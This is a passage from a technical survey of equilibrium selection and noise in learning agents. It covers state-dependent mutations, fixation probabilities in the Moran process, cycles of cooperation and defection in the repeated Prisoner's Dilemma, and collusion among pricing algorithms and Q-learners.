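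Mohammadi and colleagues prove that sufficiently risk-seeking agents select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-averse agents select the one with the better worst-case payoff. An equilibrium that is better on both counts is selected whatever the agents' attitude to risk. The theorems assume that all agents in a population have the same β. They take the limit of vanishing noise at a fixed population size, and hold only for populations above some minimum size. That minimum may grow without limit as β approaches the value where the selected equilibrium changes.

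### Error rates that depend on the state

The count of errors predicts the long-run outcome only if errors are about equally likely at every equilibrium. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that there is often no reason to expect this. If errors represent experiments, agents who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment. If errors represent miscalculations, they should be more common in complicated situations.

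Their example is a game with a = 8, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 6, in which the second equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a large population, 40% of the agents must err to leave the first equilibrium and 60% to leave the second. If the error rate is ε^α in the first basin and ε in the second, the probabilities of escape are of order ε^(0.4αN) and ε^(0.6N), so the first equilibrium is selected if α exceeds 3/2. For the Stag Hunt with 20 agents, α must exceed 15/6, or 2.5, for all-stag to be selected. If agents err 5% of the time at all-hare but 0.0125% at all-stag (α = 3), they spend 99.96% of the long run at all-stag.

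Bergin and Lipman then prove that small errors can lead to any long-run distribution that is possible without errors, for example 30% all-stag and 70% all-hare. For any model of how errors move the population, some choice of small state-dependent error rates brings the long-run behaviour as close to that distribution as desired. Adding small errors therefore narrows the predictions only when combined with assumptions about how the error rates compare across states.

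A constant ratio between the error rates doesn't change which equilibrium holds in the limit. If errors at all-stag are always a tenth as common as at all-hare, the number of errors needed to leave each equilibrium still decides the outcome as the error rates approach zero. At the particular noise level of a real system, however, a constant ratio can matter. If the error rate at all-hare is 5%, errors at all-stag need to be only about 110 times rarer for the population to divide its time equally between the two. If it is 1%, they need to be about 1,200 times rarer.

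Bergin and Lipman concluded that the theory needs a model of where errors come from. Such a model is hard to justify for people or animals, but a learning algorithm's exploration rule is written in its code.

### Exploring when dissatisfied

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, study a rule in which the exploration rate depends on the payoff. Each player holds a belief about how the others act and plays a softmax reply to it for a long block of rounds. At the end of the block it may test the belief against what it observed. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player still replaces it with probability

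$$\xi^{f(U)},$$

where U is the payoff it expects, f is an increasing function and ξ is a small number. The noise thus comes from exploration, and from rare mistakes in the tests.

In the Stag Hunt with f(U) = U and ξ = 0.1, a player whose belief has passed explores with probability 1 in 10,000 at all-stag and 1 in 1,000 at all-hare. These error rates are different powers of ξ, and Bergin and Lipman showed that selection can reverse under that condition. It does reverse in this game, which Yang and Wu use as an example, and all-stag is selected.

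The tree method explains why. A single player's exploration can set everyone searching again, because its new behaviour can make the others' tests fail. The resistance to leaving an equilibrium is therefore f(U) for the least satisfied player, whatever the size of the basin. This resistance is 4 for all-stag and 3 for both all-hare and the mixed equilibrium. The minimum-resistance tree to all-stag has a total of 3 + 3 = 6, while the minimum for either of the others is 4 + 3 = 7, so all-stag is selected. In general, the rule selects the approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player, measured by f, does best.

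A player can gain from being harder to satisfy. Suppose two players want to coordinate on opera or football. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 at the opera, 1 and 2 at football, and 0 each if they choose differently. If both use f(U) = U, both outcomes are stochastically stable. If the second player uses f(U) = U − 0.1 instead, only football is stochastically stable, because the second player is now slightly more likely to abandon opera than the first is to abandon football. The advantage disappears if the first player makes the same change.

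The theorem requires nearly exact replies, a strict test, a fine grid of possible beliefs and a set of replies varied enough for one player to disrupt all the others. It also requires the tests to err far less often than players explore, which for the Stag Hunt with ξ = 0.1 means an error probability below 10⁻⁸. Even if wrong beliefs always fell outside the tolerance by at least 0.1, the paper's formula would require blocks of about 7,600 rounds. With two players who each test half the time, all-hare would then last more than seven million rounds.

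### How long the selection takes

Stochastic stability is a limit result, so it doesn't show how long a group takes to reach the selected equilibrium. That time can be so long that the result doesn't matter in practice. A group of 100 agents that starts with everyone playing stag takes 370 billion rounds on average to reach the selected equilibrium. Over any realistic period, the group's starting point predicts its behaviour better than the selected equilibrium does.

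The wait can be much shorter if agents interact only with their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose the 20 stag hunters form a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours. An agent hunts stag only if both neighbours do, because with one hare neighbour it faces a stag share of 50%, below the required 75%. As before, one agent revises at a time and errs with probability 0.05.

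Suppose one agent tries hare. It may change back, but about two times in three one of its two neighbours revises first and joins it. Each of the two now has a hare neighbour, which is enough to make it prefer hare. The same is true of the stag hunters next to them, so they switch when they revise. The cluster gains about 1.8 agents in the time that each agent revises once. The whole ring is playing hare after about a dozen revisions per agent, compared with 715 when everyone interacts with everyone. For 100 agents, it takes at most about 55 revisions per agent on the ring and 21 billion when everyone interacts with everyone.

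Returning to stag hunting is still hard, because half the agents on the ring must err, in alternating positions, before the rest have a reason to hunt stag. Local interaction therefore speeds up the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium but does not make the higher-payoff equilibrium easier to reach. Sandholm surveys three kinds of model that predict an outcome regardless of history and argues that only those with local interaction do so credibly.

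*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (2000) finds that a population also changes equilibrium sooner if it can pause at stable states along the way. If a move needs ten simultaneous errors and each has probability 0.01, the wait is of order 10²⁰ rounds. If the population can pause after every two errors, and going back from each stable state takes more than two, the wait is about 50,000 rounds, 10,000 for each of five steps. Both routes take ten errors, so estimating the wait from the total number of errors alone can badly overstate it.

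### Small noise and large populations

Stochastic stability describes the limit in which the noise goes to zero while the population size stays fixed. The exit-time exponents for large populations instead come from fixing the error rate and increasing the number of agents. In the Stag Hunt in rounds, both limits select all-hare. At a 5% error rate, the exponent of the exit time is 0.225 per agent at all-stag and 1.70 at all-hare. The all-hare exponent is larger by ½ ln[(1 − ε)/ε], where ε is the error rate, so all-hare is favoured at every error rate below one half.

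When agents imitate, the long-run equilibrium can depend on whether the mutation rate is taken to zero before or after the population is taken to infinity. In Hawk-Dove, a mixed population of imitators eventually loses one strategy, and then only a mutation can bring it back. Suppose the mixture lasts a billion rounds on average and any mutant restores it. If a mutant appears once in a million rounds, the population is mixed 99.9% of the time. If one appears once in a trillion rounds, it is mixed 0.1% of the time. Taking the mutation rate to zero first therefore selects the uniform populations, while taking the population to infinity first selects the mixture.

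In 2016, Sandholm and Staudigl studied the combined limit for agents who make noisy best replies. They let the noise vanish first and then the population grow, and showed that the escape costs can be calculated by finding a least-cost path in a continuous model. Mohammadi and colleagues take the limits in the same order. For an actual system with a known population and error rate, comparing the two escape rates directly is safer, as in the example of the imitators.

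### Pricing algorithms

Equilibrium selection matters in practice for firms that let algorithms set prices or output. In a repeated market, competing in every round is an equilibrium. Keeping prices high can be another, if the firms punish anyone who undercuts. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which Q-learners reach high prices sustained by such punishments. It also cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. That pattern is consistent with collusion, but it doesn't show how the algorithms achieved it.

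*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the hypothesis-testing rule to games with changing states and noisy observations. Players now explore less when their discounted future payoff is higher, and the rule again selects approximate equilibria that are best for the least satisfied player. Wang and Wu apply the rule to Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises.

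Suppose two firms have no costs, choose whole-number quantities and sell at a price of 12 minus total output. In the competitive equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3, both would earn 18, but a firm that cheated could earn 20 for one round. Wang and Wu's proof uses a strategy that starts with the low output and returns to competition for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation. With accurate monitoring, two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating here if the discount factor is above 0.62, because the cheat gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in each of the next two rounds.

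The selection result favours an equilibrium in which the worst-off firm earns more than under competition, because the firms there explore less and are slower to leave. Wang and Wu prove that, if firms remember enough rounds, are patient enough and observe outputs accurately enough, learning parameters exist for which every stochastically stable state gives every firm more than the lowest competitive profit. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the best that equal outputs allow. A longer memory never lowers the selected minimum value, as the firms perceive it, because they can ignore the extra rounds.

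Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable under these conditions, which are demanding. The firms need a model of the market, learning blocks that start and stop together, and repeated restarts to collect data on the opening rounds. The number of histories grows quickly with memory. In the example, with outputs from 0 to 12 and a memory of two rounds, each firm needs a belief about its rival for 28,731 histories. If firms draw new beliefs uniformly, they are extremely unlikely to find matching punishment strategies soon, and the theorem sets no limit on how long the search takes.

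Stronger selection between the equilibria also makes learning slower. Suppose f is proportional to discounted profit, with values under competition and collusion in the ratio 16 to 18. For exploration to be ten times rarer under collusion, a firm under competition must explore only once in 100 million successful tests. A steeper f would allow faster learning, but its designer would need to know roughly what the two profit levels are.

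Given this result, a regulator could examine whether the code's exploration rate depends on the firm's earnings. If firms explored at the same rate whatever they earned, every equilibrium would be equally hard to leave and this mechanism would no longer favour collusion, though other mechanisms could still produce it.

### Q-learners that cooperate

Ordinary Q-learners can keep prices high without profit-dependent exploration. *Spontaneous coupling of Q-learning algorithms in equilibrium* (Conjeaud, 2023) studies two ε-greedy learners without memory in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They alternate between cooperation and defection because each updates only the action it has just taken, the same effect that Geng and colleagues analysed. Without memory, the learners cannot punish each other, so their cooperation depends only on slow learning.

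Conjeaud then lets the owners of the algorithms choose their exploration rates. An owner profits from exploring more as long as the other algorithm keeps cooperating, because the owner's algorithm exploits the other more often. Too much exploration ends the cooperation. He proves that zero exploration by both is an equilibrium between the owners, and that every equilibrium involves some cooperation. The analysis assumes that play settles into a regular long-run pattern, an assumption his simulations generally support.

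Bertrand and colleagues study learners that remember the previous round and can therefore retaliate. They prove that these learners can move from always defecting to Pavlov (also called win-stay, lose-shift), a strategy that cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. The proof follows learning from given starting values, so it needs no long-run distribution.

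Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3.6, mutual defection pays 2 and the discount factor is 0.6. Without exploration, the path has three stages:

- Both players defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5, the value of defecting forever. If their estimate for cooperating there is above 5, it eventually becomes the higher one, and they try cooperation.
- They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate. Their estimate for defecting after cooperation falls towards 6.5.
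- If their estimate for cooperating after cooperation lies between 6.5 and 9, it eventually becomes the higher one. They then cooperate in every round, and this estimate rises towards 9, which confirms the choice.

The starting estimates must therefore be optimistic, but within certain ranges. If the estimate for cooperating after cooperation starts below 6.5, the players keep alternating. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with a little exploration and small learning steps, the players reach Pavlov or the alternating strategy with high probability, in a time proportional to 1/α. In their simulations (100 runs of 2,000 steps for each setting), cooperation was more likely at smaller step sizes and exploration rates, and never appeared at an exploration rate of 0.2. Agents with small neural networks also learned Pavlov, after about 6,000 iterations. They had first trained against a random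 opponent, which gave them suitable starting estimates.

This proof gives a realistic timescale, which the selection theorems lack, but its conclusion depends on the starting values. It also assumes self-play, in which both players act from a single shared table of estimates and so always switch strategy together. Two separate learners can switch at different times. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners move between several strategies and play Pavlov most of the time. They note that proving how much of the time would require analysing the long-run distribution of the learning process, which they leave for future work.

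## Rare invasions and the collapse of cooperation in finite populations

In the models of equilibrium selection, a population usually leaves an equilibrium because several agents err at about the same time. When agents copy one another, a single deviation can be enough to move the population, since others may adopt it and spread it further. Biologists have studied such takeovers for decades, and their methods show how a population that cooperates in every round can lose its protection against defectors.

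### The Moran process

The standard model is the Moran process. At each step, a randomly chosen individual dies and another's offspring replaces it. Individuals reproduce with probability proportional to their fitness, usually 1 − w + wπ, where π is the average payoff and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. For learning agents, each step represents one agent replacing its strategy with a successful agent's.

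Suppose n of the N individuals are mutants, meaning that they use a new strategy, and let f(n) and b(n) again be the probabilities that n rises or falls by one at each step. Let φ(n) be the probability that the mutants eventually take over the whole population. Since φ(n) must equal its expected value one step later,

$$\varphi(n+1)-\varphi(n)=\frac{b(n)}{f(n)}\,\big[\varphi(n)-\varphi(n-1)\big].$$

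With φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1, adding up these differences gives the fixation probability of a single mutant:

$$\rho=\varphi(1)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{n=1}^{k}\frac{b(n)}{f(n)}}.$$

In the Moran process, b(n)/f(n) is the residents' fitness divided by the mutants'. If the two fitnesses are equal, every product is 1 and ρ = 1/N. This is the neutral benchmark, and selection favours a mutant's takeover if ρ exceeds 1/N.

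If a mutant's fitness is always r times a resident's, the formula reduces to

$$\rho=\frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^N}.$$

In a population of 100, a mutant with a 10% advantage takes over only 9% of the time, because most new strategies die out while they are still rare. A mutant with a 1% disadvantage still takes over with probability 0.0058, more than half the probability for a neutral mutant. In a population of 1,000, the disadvantaged mutant's probability is about 4 in 10 million.

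### The one-third rule

In most games, a mutant's advantage depends on how common the mutant is. In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki, Taylor and Fudenberg derived a simple rule for two-action games in which everyone using the same action is a strict equilibrium, whichever action it is. Let x* be the share of mutants above which the mutant action earns more. If selection is weak and the population is large, selection favours mutants taking over the population when x* is below one third.

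Weak selection here means that wN is small. The fixation probability is then approximately

$$\rho\approx\frac1N\left[1+wN\int_0^1(1-x)\,\Delta(x)\,dx\right],$$

where Δ(x) is the mutants' payoff advantage when their share is x. The factor 1 − x gives more weight to the early stages of an invasion, which every successful mutant must survive. Since Δ is a straight line, its weighted average is proportional to its value at the weighted mean of x, which is one third.

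In the Stag Hunt the threshold for hare is one quarter, so selection favours a single hare hunter taking over a population of stag hunters, even though it earns less than they do at first. For N = 1,000 and w = 0.0001, its chance of taking over is about 1.7% above the neutral value, while the chance for a single stag hunter among hare hunters is about 8% below it.

Resisting invasion by a few mutants is thus not enough for stability in a finite population. Molina and Earn (2021) describe the stricter definition proposed in the 2004 paper, which also requires selection to oppose the mutant's fixation.

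Reciprocators can also invade a population of defectors. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, calculate that a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of 100 defectors with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. The first tit-for-tat player earns the same as the defectors around it, so it has no advantage until there is a second one to cooperate with. On average, about 77 tit-for-tat mutants have to appear before one succeeds.

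### The cycle through tit-for-tat

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied populations with three strategies: always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat. Always-defect is the only strict equilibrium, but finite populations with rare mutation cycled from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back. In some cases the population spent nearly all its time at tit-for-tat.

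Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, give the payoffs of this model. Two players meet for ten rounds. In each round mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, while a defector gets 5 from a cooperator and leaves it with 0.1. Tit-for-tat players also pay a cost for remembering the partner's last move. With a cost of 0.8, the totals are:

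| | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-defect** | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 8.3 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| **Always-cooperate** | 1 | 30 | 30 |

An unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players avoids the cost of playing tit-for-tat and earns 30 instead of 29.2. A defector among unconditional cooperators earns 50. Among defectors, both other strategies earn less than 10, so only always-defect is a strict equilibrium.

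The fixation formula shows where the cycle needs noise. Take 100 agents, let fitness equal payoff (w = 1), and let mutations be so rare that each mutant strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears:

| Step | Probability that a single mutant takes over |
|---|---|
| Always-defect to tit-for-tat | 0.019 |
| Tit-for-tat to always-cooperate | 0.029 |
| Always-cooperate to always-defect | 0.41 |

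Selection favours the second and third steps, from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and then back to always-defect, as soon as one mutant appears. The first step, from always-defect to tit-for-tat, is an escape. Tit-for-tat earns more than always-defect only once it makes up about a tenth of the population, so it has to reach that share by chance. If all mutations are equally likely, the population spends about 58% of its time at always-defect, 39% at tit-for-tat and 3% at always-cooperate.

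Longer games make tit-for-tat more successful. With 100 rounds instead of ten, the gain from mutual cooperation is about ten times as large, but a tit-for-tat player still loses only the first round to a defector and has the same 0.8 deducted from its payoff. The share of the population that tit-for-tat needs to outperform defectors falls below 1%, and its chance of taking over from them rises to 0.089. The population then spends about 87% of its time playing tit-for-tat.

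A larger population can have the opposite effect. With ten rounds and 1,000 agents, a single tit-for-tat player's chance of taking over a population of defectors falls to about two in a million, because around 100 agents must now adopt the strategy before selection favours it. The population spends more than 99.9% of its time at always-defect. Selection is far too strong here for the one-third rule to apply. The rule would otherwise predict that selection favours tit-for-tat, since the threshold is only 10%.

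### What the averaged model predicts

In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) analyse an averaged model of the game with infinitely many rounds. Without mutation, if playing tit-for-tat lowers a player's payoff even slightly, defectors take over and cooperation dies out.

Imhof and colleagues found that adding mutation to the equations for an infinite population produces a stable cycle for some costs and mutation rates. Toupo and colleagues showed that any one of the six possible kinds of mutation, such as from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate, can produce a cycle on its own. Cycling between cooperation and defection therefore doesn't prove that an escape has occurred.

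Bladon and colleagues calculate what the averaged model does at a cost of 0.8. Below a mutation rate of about 0.16%, it has an attractor near always-defect and an unstable mixture of all three strategies. Between 0.16% and 0.5% the mixture is also stable. Above 0.5% the attractor near always-defect no longer exists, and the mixture is the only resting point. (The rate here is the chance of mutating to each of the other two strategies.)

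Finite populations keep oscillating around this mixture even where the averaged model spirals into it. In a simulation with 12,000 agents and a mutation rate of 1%, these oscillations, called quasi-cycles, had a typical period of about 125 time units, with each agent coming up for replacement about once per unit. The size of the oscillations falls only with the square root of the population. Bladon and colleagues estimate that they can be about as large as the strategies' shares of the population in populations of up to about 10,000.

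The same game can produce a cycle that also appears in the averaged model, a quasi-cycle around a stable point, and rare escapes from defection. Solving the averaged equations with the actual mutation rate identifies the first, and varying the population size distinguishes the other two.

### How a defection cascade begins

Cooperation can also collapse if no payoff is deducted for using tit-for-tat. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how this happens in a game where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.75, so it lasts four rounds on average.

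At first everybody plays tit-for-tat. A lone defector gets 4 in its first round with each partner and 1 afterwards, which averages 1.75 per round. The others earn 3, so the defector's strategy dies out.

Next, a mutation produces an unconditional cooperator. It earns exactly as much as everyone else, because nobody defects and its willingness to tolerate defection makes no difference. Its share of the population then changes only by chance, a process called neutral drift. Usually the new strategy dies out, but sometimes it becomes common. Everyone still cooperates in every round, but a defector now does better:

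| Share of unconditional cooperators | Rounds with cooperation | Payoff of a cooperator | Payoff of the first defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3 | 1.75 |
| 25% | 100% | 3 | 2.31 |
| 50% | 100% | 3 | 2.88 |
| 75% | 100% | 3 | 3.44 |
| 100% | 100% | 3 | 4.00 |

Once unconditional cooperators exceed 56% of the population, the first defector earns more than anyone else and others begin to copy it.

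The exact solution of the replicator equation for this game shows that the result depends on how far the drift has gone. If unconditional cooperators initially make up between 56% and 83% of the population, the invasion eventually fails. Defectors spread at the expense of unconditional cooperators, but tit-for-tat players lose less to defectors and become more common relative to unconditional cooperators, until defection is no longer advantageous. If 70% are unconditional cooperators at the start, defectors reach about 19% of the population and then disappear, leaving only 32% unconditional cooperators, which restores much of the population's resistance to invasion.

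When more than 83% of agents do not retaliate, defectors take over completely in a defection cascade. Everyone's payoff falls from 3 to 1, although the population's behaviour had not changed before the first defector appeared.

García and van Veelen call this kind of sequence an indirect invasion. A neutral mutant enters first and allows a strategy to invade that could not have done so on its own. Defectors can also be invaded this way. A version of tit-for-tat that starts with defection is neutral among defectors, and once it is common, a strategy that starts by cooperating can invade.

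In simulations from 2016, García and van Veelen measured how often populations leave an equilibrium through indirect invasion. They represented strategies as programs of unlimited length, so that mutation could eventually produce any of them. Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions out of equilibria in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. They counted a chain of neutral mutants followed by an advantageous one as a single invasion, and ignored strategies outside the most common 90% of the population so that short-lived mutants would not count as transitions.

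The share probably rises with population size, N, because direct invasions become exponentially rarer as N grows, while neutral takeovers do not. A direct invasion is less likely in a larger population because it has to overcome selection. For neutral drift, if each agent mutates into an unconditional cooperator with probability μ per generation, there are Nμ such mutants per generation. Each takes over with probability 1/N, so neutral takeovers begin at a rate of μ per generation, regardless of population size. Each takeover lasts about N generations, so it takes longer in a large population.

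García and van Veelen also cite their proof that an indirect invasion can end any equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the game is long enough and all strategies are possible. More sophisticated strategies therefore cannot stop the cycles, although the proof does not show how long cooperation lasts between collapses.

### Why observed cooperation can hide the danger

Every row of the table has the same cooperation rate and average payoff, so neither can be used to tell how close the population is to collapse. Resistance depends on how agents would respond to a defection, which can't be observed while everyone cooperates. The Q-learners that cooperated for two million steps had a similar hidden variable, their outdated estimate of the value of defecting.

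A researcher could measure resistance by introducing a single defector and recording what it earns. Occasional mistakes would also show who retaliates, but they can speed up the loss of resistance. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two can keep retaliating against each other for a long time. Baek and colleagues note that unconditional cooperators avoid this, so selection as well as drift then favours them.

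Cooperation based on reputation can collapse in a similar way. In some models, agents help only partners with a good reputation, and a social norm determines which actions earn one. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compare a model where all agents share one fixed norm with one where norms can evolve. When norms can evolve, agents may behave identically while holding different norms, so the norms drift and cooperation collapses.

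### Noise that reverses the direction of selection

Noise can also help cooperators. The Moran process assumes a fixed population size, but cooperators often support a larger population than defectors do. *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (Constable, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) models organisms that produce a shared resource, such as an enzyme that helps all their neighbours digest food. Producers reproduce a small fraction ε more slowly than non-producers because making the resource takes energy. In the averaged model, non-producers always take over, and the population then shrinks.

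Suppose a population of producers has $N_x$ members and one of non-producers has $N_y$, which is smaller. If production costs nothing, a single non-producer takes over from producers with probability $1/N_x$, and a single producer takes over from non-producers with probability $1/N_y$. The producer has the better chance because it has fewer residents to replace. When production has a cost, this advantage competes with it. Written in terms of the two population sizes, the condition for producers to be the better invaders is

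$$\varepsilon<\frac{1}{N_y}\ln\frac{N_x}{N_y}.$$

Producers can bear a cost of up to 0.41% when the populations are 150 and 100, but only 0.0041% when they are 15,000 and 10,000. In a single well-mixed population, the effect therefore matters only if the population is small or the cost is tiny.

The effect is stronger if the organisms live in many small patches and rarely move between them. Producer patches hold more individuals, so they send out more migrants, which doubles the disadvantage that producers can withstand. The limit on this disadvantage then depends on patch size, so the whole population can be very large. In a simulation with 10,000 patches, non-producers took over under the averaged model, but producers became more common once noise was included. The advantage disappears if the organisms or the enzyme spread too quickly between patches.

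Constable and colleagues compare their results with an experiment on yeast growing on a plate. Non-producers that began as 1% of the population declined and were undetectable after about 800 generations. The decline agrees with the model but does not show that noise caused it.

This reversal comes from a term of order 1/N that noise adds to the average drift, not from an escape. The term can outweigh selection when selection is equally weak. Whether noise favours cooperation depends on how the altruism works. McLeod and Day (2019), in *Social evolution under demographic stochasticity*, show that noise always favours altruism that changes the recipient's death rate, but can favour or oppose altruism that changes the birth rate, depending on how fast individuals are replaced relative to the size of the population.

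### Mutation rates, strategies and copying rules

Mutation produces the neutral cooperators that weaken a population, but also the defectors that put those cooperators at a disadvantage. In the game of García and van Veelen, if 1% of the population defects, tit-for-tat players earn 0.0075 more per round than unconditional cooperators, or 0.25% of their payoff. If fitness is proportional to payoff, this advantage has little effect among 100 agents, where drift is stronger, but it easily outweighs drift among 10,000.

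Simulations show the same dependence on population size. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) studies agents whose probability of cooperating depends on the previous round. In one set of runs, cooperators gave up 95% of the benefit their partners received, which makes cooperation hard to sustain. Populations usually lost cooperation because reciprocators drifted towards leniency. More mutation shortened the cooperative periods in populations of 100 agents. In populations of 500 or 1,000, the periods stayed about as long or grew longer, until mutation became too frequent for selection to work. With 1,000 agents and strong selection, the population cooperated nearly all the time at mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%, but spent more time defecting than cooperating at rates below 0.01%.

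These results restrict what we can conclude from the theory of rare mutations. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) analyse the rare-mutation limit for a broad class of imitation rules that includes the Moran process. Exact calculations are possible in that limit, but the population is nearly always uniform, so it lacks the mixture of strategies that protects cooperation in Nowak's large populations. Cooperation can last in those large populations even though an indirect invasion is always possible.

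The level of cooperation also depends on which strategies the model includes. García and Traulsen criticise the three-strategy model of Imhof and colleagues because two of its three strategies are cooperative, which favours cooperation from the start. When they add the other strategies that respond to a partner's last move, cooperation falls modestly. Baek and colleagues use four such strategies, including one that does the opposite of its partner's last move, and the population spends 61.9% of its time at always-defect.

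The results change again when agents also take their own last move into account, which gives 16 strategies. When the cost of cooperation is low, agents play Pavlov, the strategy that Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners reached, most often, at 26.0% of the time compared with 10.9% for always-defect. At a higher cost, always-defect leads with 26.6%, compared with 7.8% for Pavlov. Pavlov cooperates again after mutual defection, so a defector can exploit it every other round, which earns more than mutual cooperation once the cost exceeds half the benefit.

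Nowak's agents reached high payoffs partly because mutation often gave them cooperation probabilities close to 0 or 1. When he drew these probabilities uniformly, the populations solved few of the games. Payoffs may also change over time. In the simulations in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), cooperative strategies were robust at first, but defectors soon replaced them as the payoffs evolved along with the strategies.

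The copying rule seems to matter less, as long as agents do copy. Bladon and colleagues compared four rules, including the Moran process and the Fermi rule, and found the same kinds of behaviour under all of them, though the boundaries between these behaviours differed between rules. Under the Fermi rule, the mixture of strategies was unstable over a much wider range of costs and mutation rates, and the quasi-cycles were faster.

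Replacing imitation with individual choice can have a larger effect. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* compares the two for agents who interact only with their neighbours. Some agents used extortion, a strategy that secures a larger share of the gains than the partner gets. Two copying rules gave the same outcomes as in well-mixed populations. When agents instead chose their best reply to their neighbours, extortion became stable and helped cooperators survive.

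### Imitation and individual learning

García and Traulsen expect mechanisms that align individual and group interests to work however agents learn. This is plausible for the incentives, but drift works differently when agents learn alone. Cross learning illustrates the difference because it has the same averaged model as imitation, the replicator equation.

If a Cross learner chooses between tit-for-tat and always-cooperate at the start of each game, in a population where nobody defects, both choices earn the same reward. The learner's probability x of choosing always-cooperate therefore doesn't change on average, but it drifts randomly until the learner is almost committed to one strategy. The chance that the learner ends at always-cooperate is whatever x currently is, just as a neutral strategy with a share x takes over a population of imitators with probability x.

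When 100 Cross learners each start with x = 0.3, they drift independently. About 30 of them end as unconditional cooperators, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the share is extremely unlikely to pass the 56% at which defection becomes advantageous. In a population of 100 imitators with the same initial share, copying makes the whole population drift together, and there is a 30% chance that everyone becomes an unconditional cooperator.

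Other learning rules may not drift. A Q-learner that keeps a table with separate estimates for each situation never revises its response to defection if it never encounters one. A Q-learner that uses a neural network can still change its response, because training on other situations alters the same parameters.

Imitation is a reasonable model when strategies are copied, for example when firms switch to a competitor's successful software or a developer replaces weak agents with copies of strong ones. It also describes some dangers for agents that learn separately but share parameters or training data, since their responses to defection can drift together. For agents that learn independently, the imitation model's fixation probabilities and rates of indirect invasion do not apply, even if the averaged model is the same.

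## Noise in reinforcement-learning agents

Sampling noise can move agents from one equilibrium to another even when they learn separately rather than copy one another's strategies. The new equilibrium may be better or worse for them. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) has the clearest comparison of learning with and without this noise, and the noisy learners cooperated more.

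### Noise that leads to cooperation

In one version of the game, each agent gets a reward of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and its partner gets −0.2. The two agents remember the previous round, so each has to learn what to do after each of its four possible outcomes. They use ε-greedy exploration and learn with Expected SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that values the next situation by the average value of the agent's actions, weighted by how likely it is to take each one, instead of by the value of its best action.

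Three pairs of strategies can be equilibria: both agents always defect, both play grim trigger (which in this game means cooperating only after a round of mutual cooperation), or both play win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners reached. Only win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation quickly after a mistake. After one accidental defection, both players defect for a round and then cooperate again. Two grim-trigger players would keep defecting until both happened to cooperate by accident in the same round.

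Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the noise by using an infinite batch, so that the starting estimates alone decided the outcome. At most 40 to 50% of 250 random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. They then simulated 1,000 runs with batches of 2,048 and of 4,096 rounds, and more than 80% ended at win-stay, lose-shift. These noisy learners did better despite a less favourable learning rate of 0.3, at which more than half of the starting points lead noise-free learners to always-defect. In further simulations with batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and other learning and exploration rates, the share of runs ending at win-stay, lose-shift came close to 100% in many settings.

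The likely cause is that runs leave the other strategies more easily than they leave win-stay, lose-shift. The shares of runs at always-defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share at win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn offer this explanation only as a hypothesis and note that the fluctuations lack a formal treatment.

The paper's stability conditions explain part of the pattern. At an exploration rate of 0.1, grim trigger is an equilibrium only if the discount factor is below 0.90 or 0.93, depending on the payoffs. The runs used 0.99, so agents would have abandoned grim trigger even without noise and needed noise only to leave always-defect.

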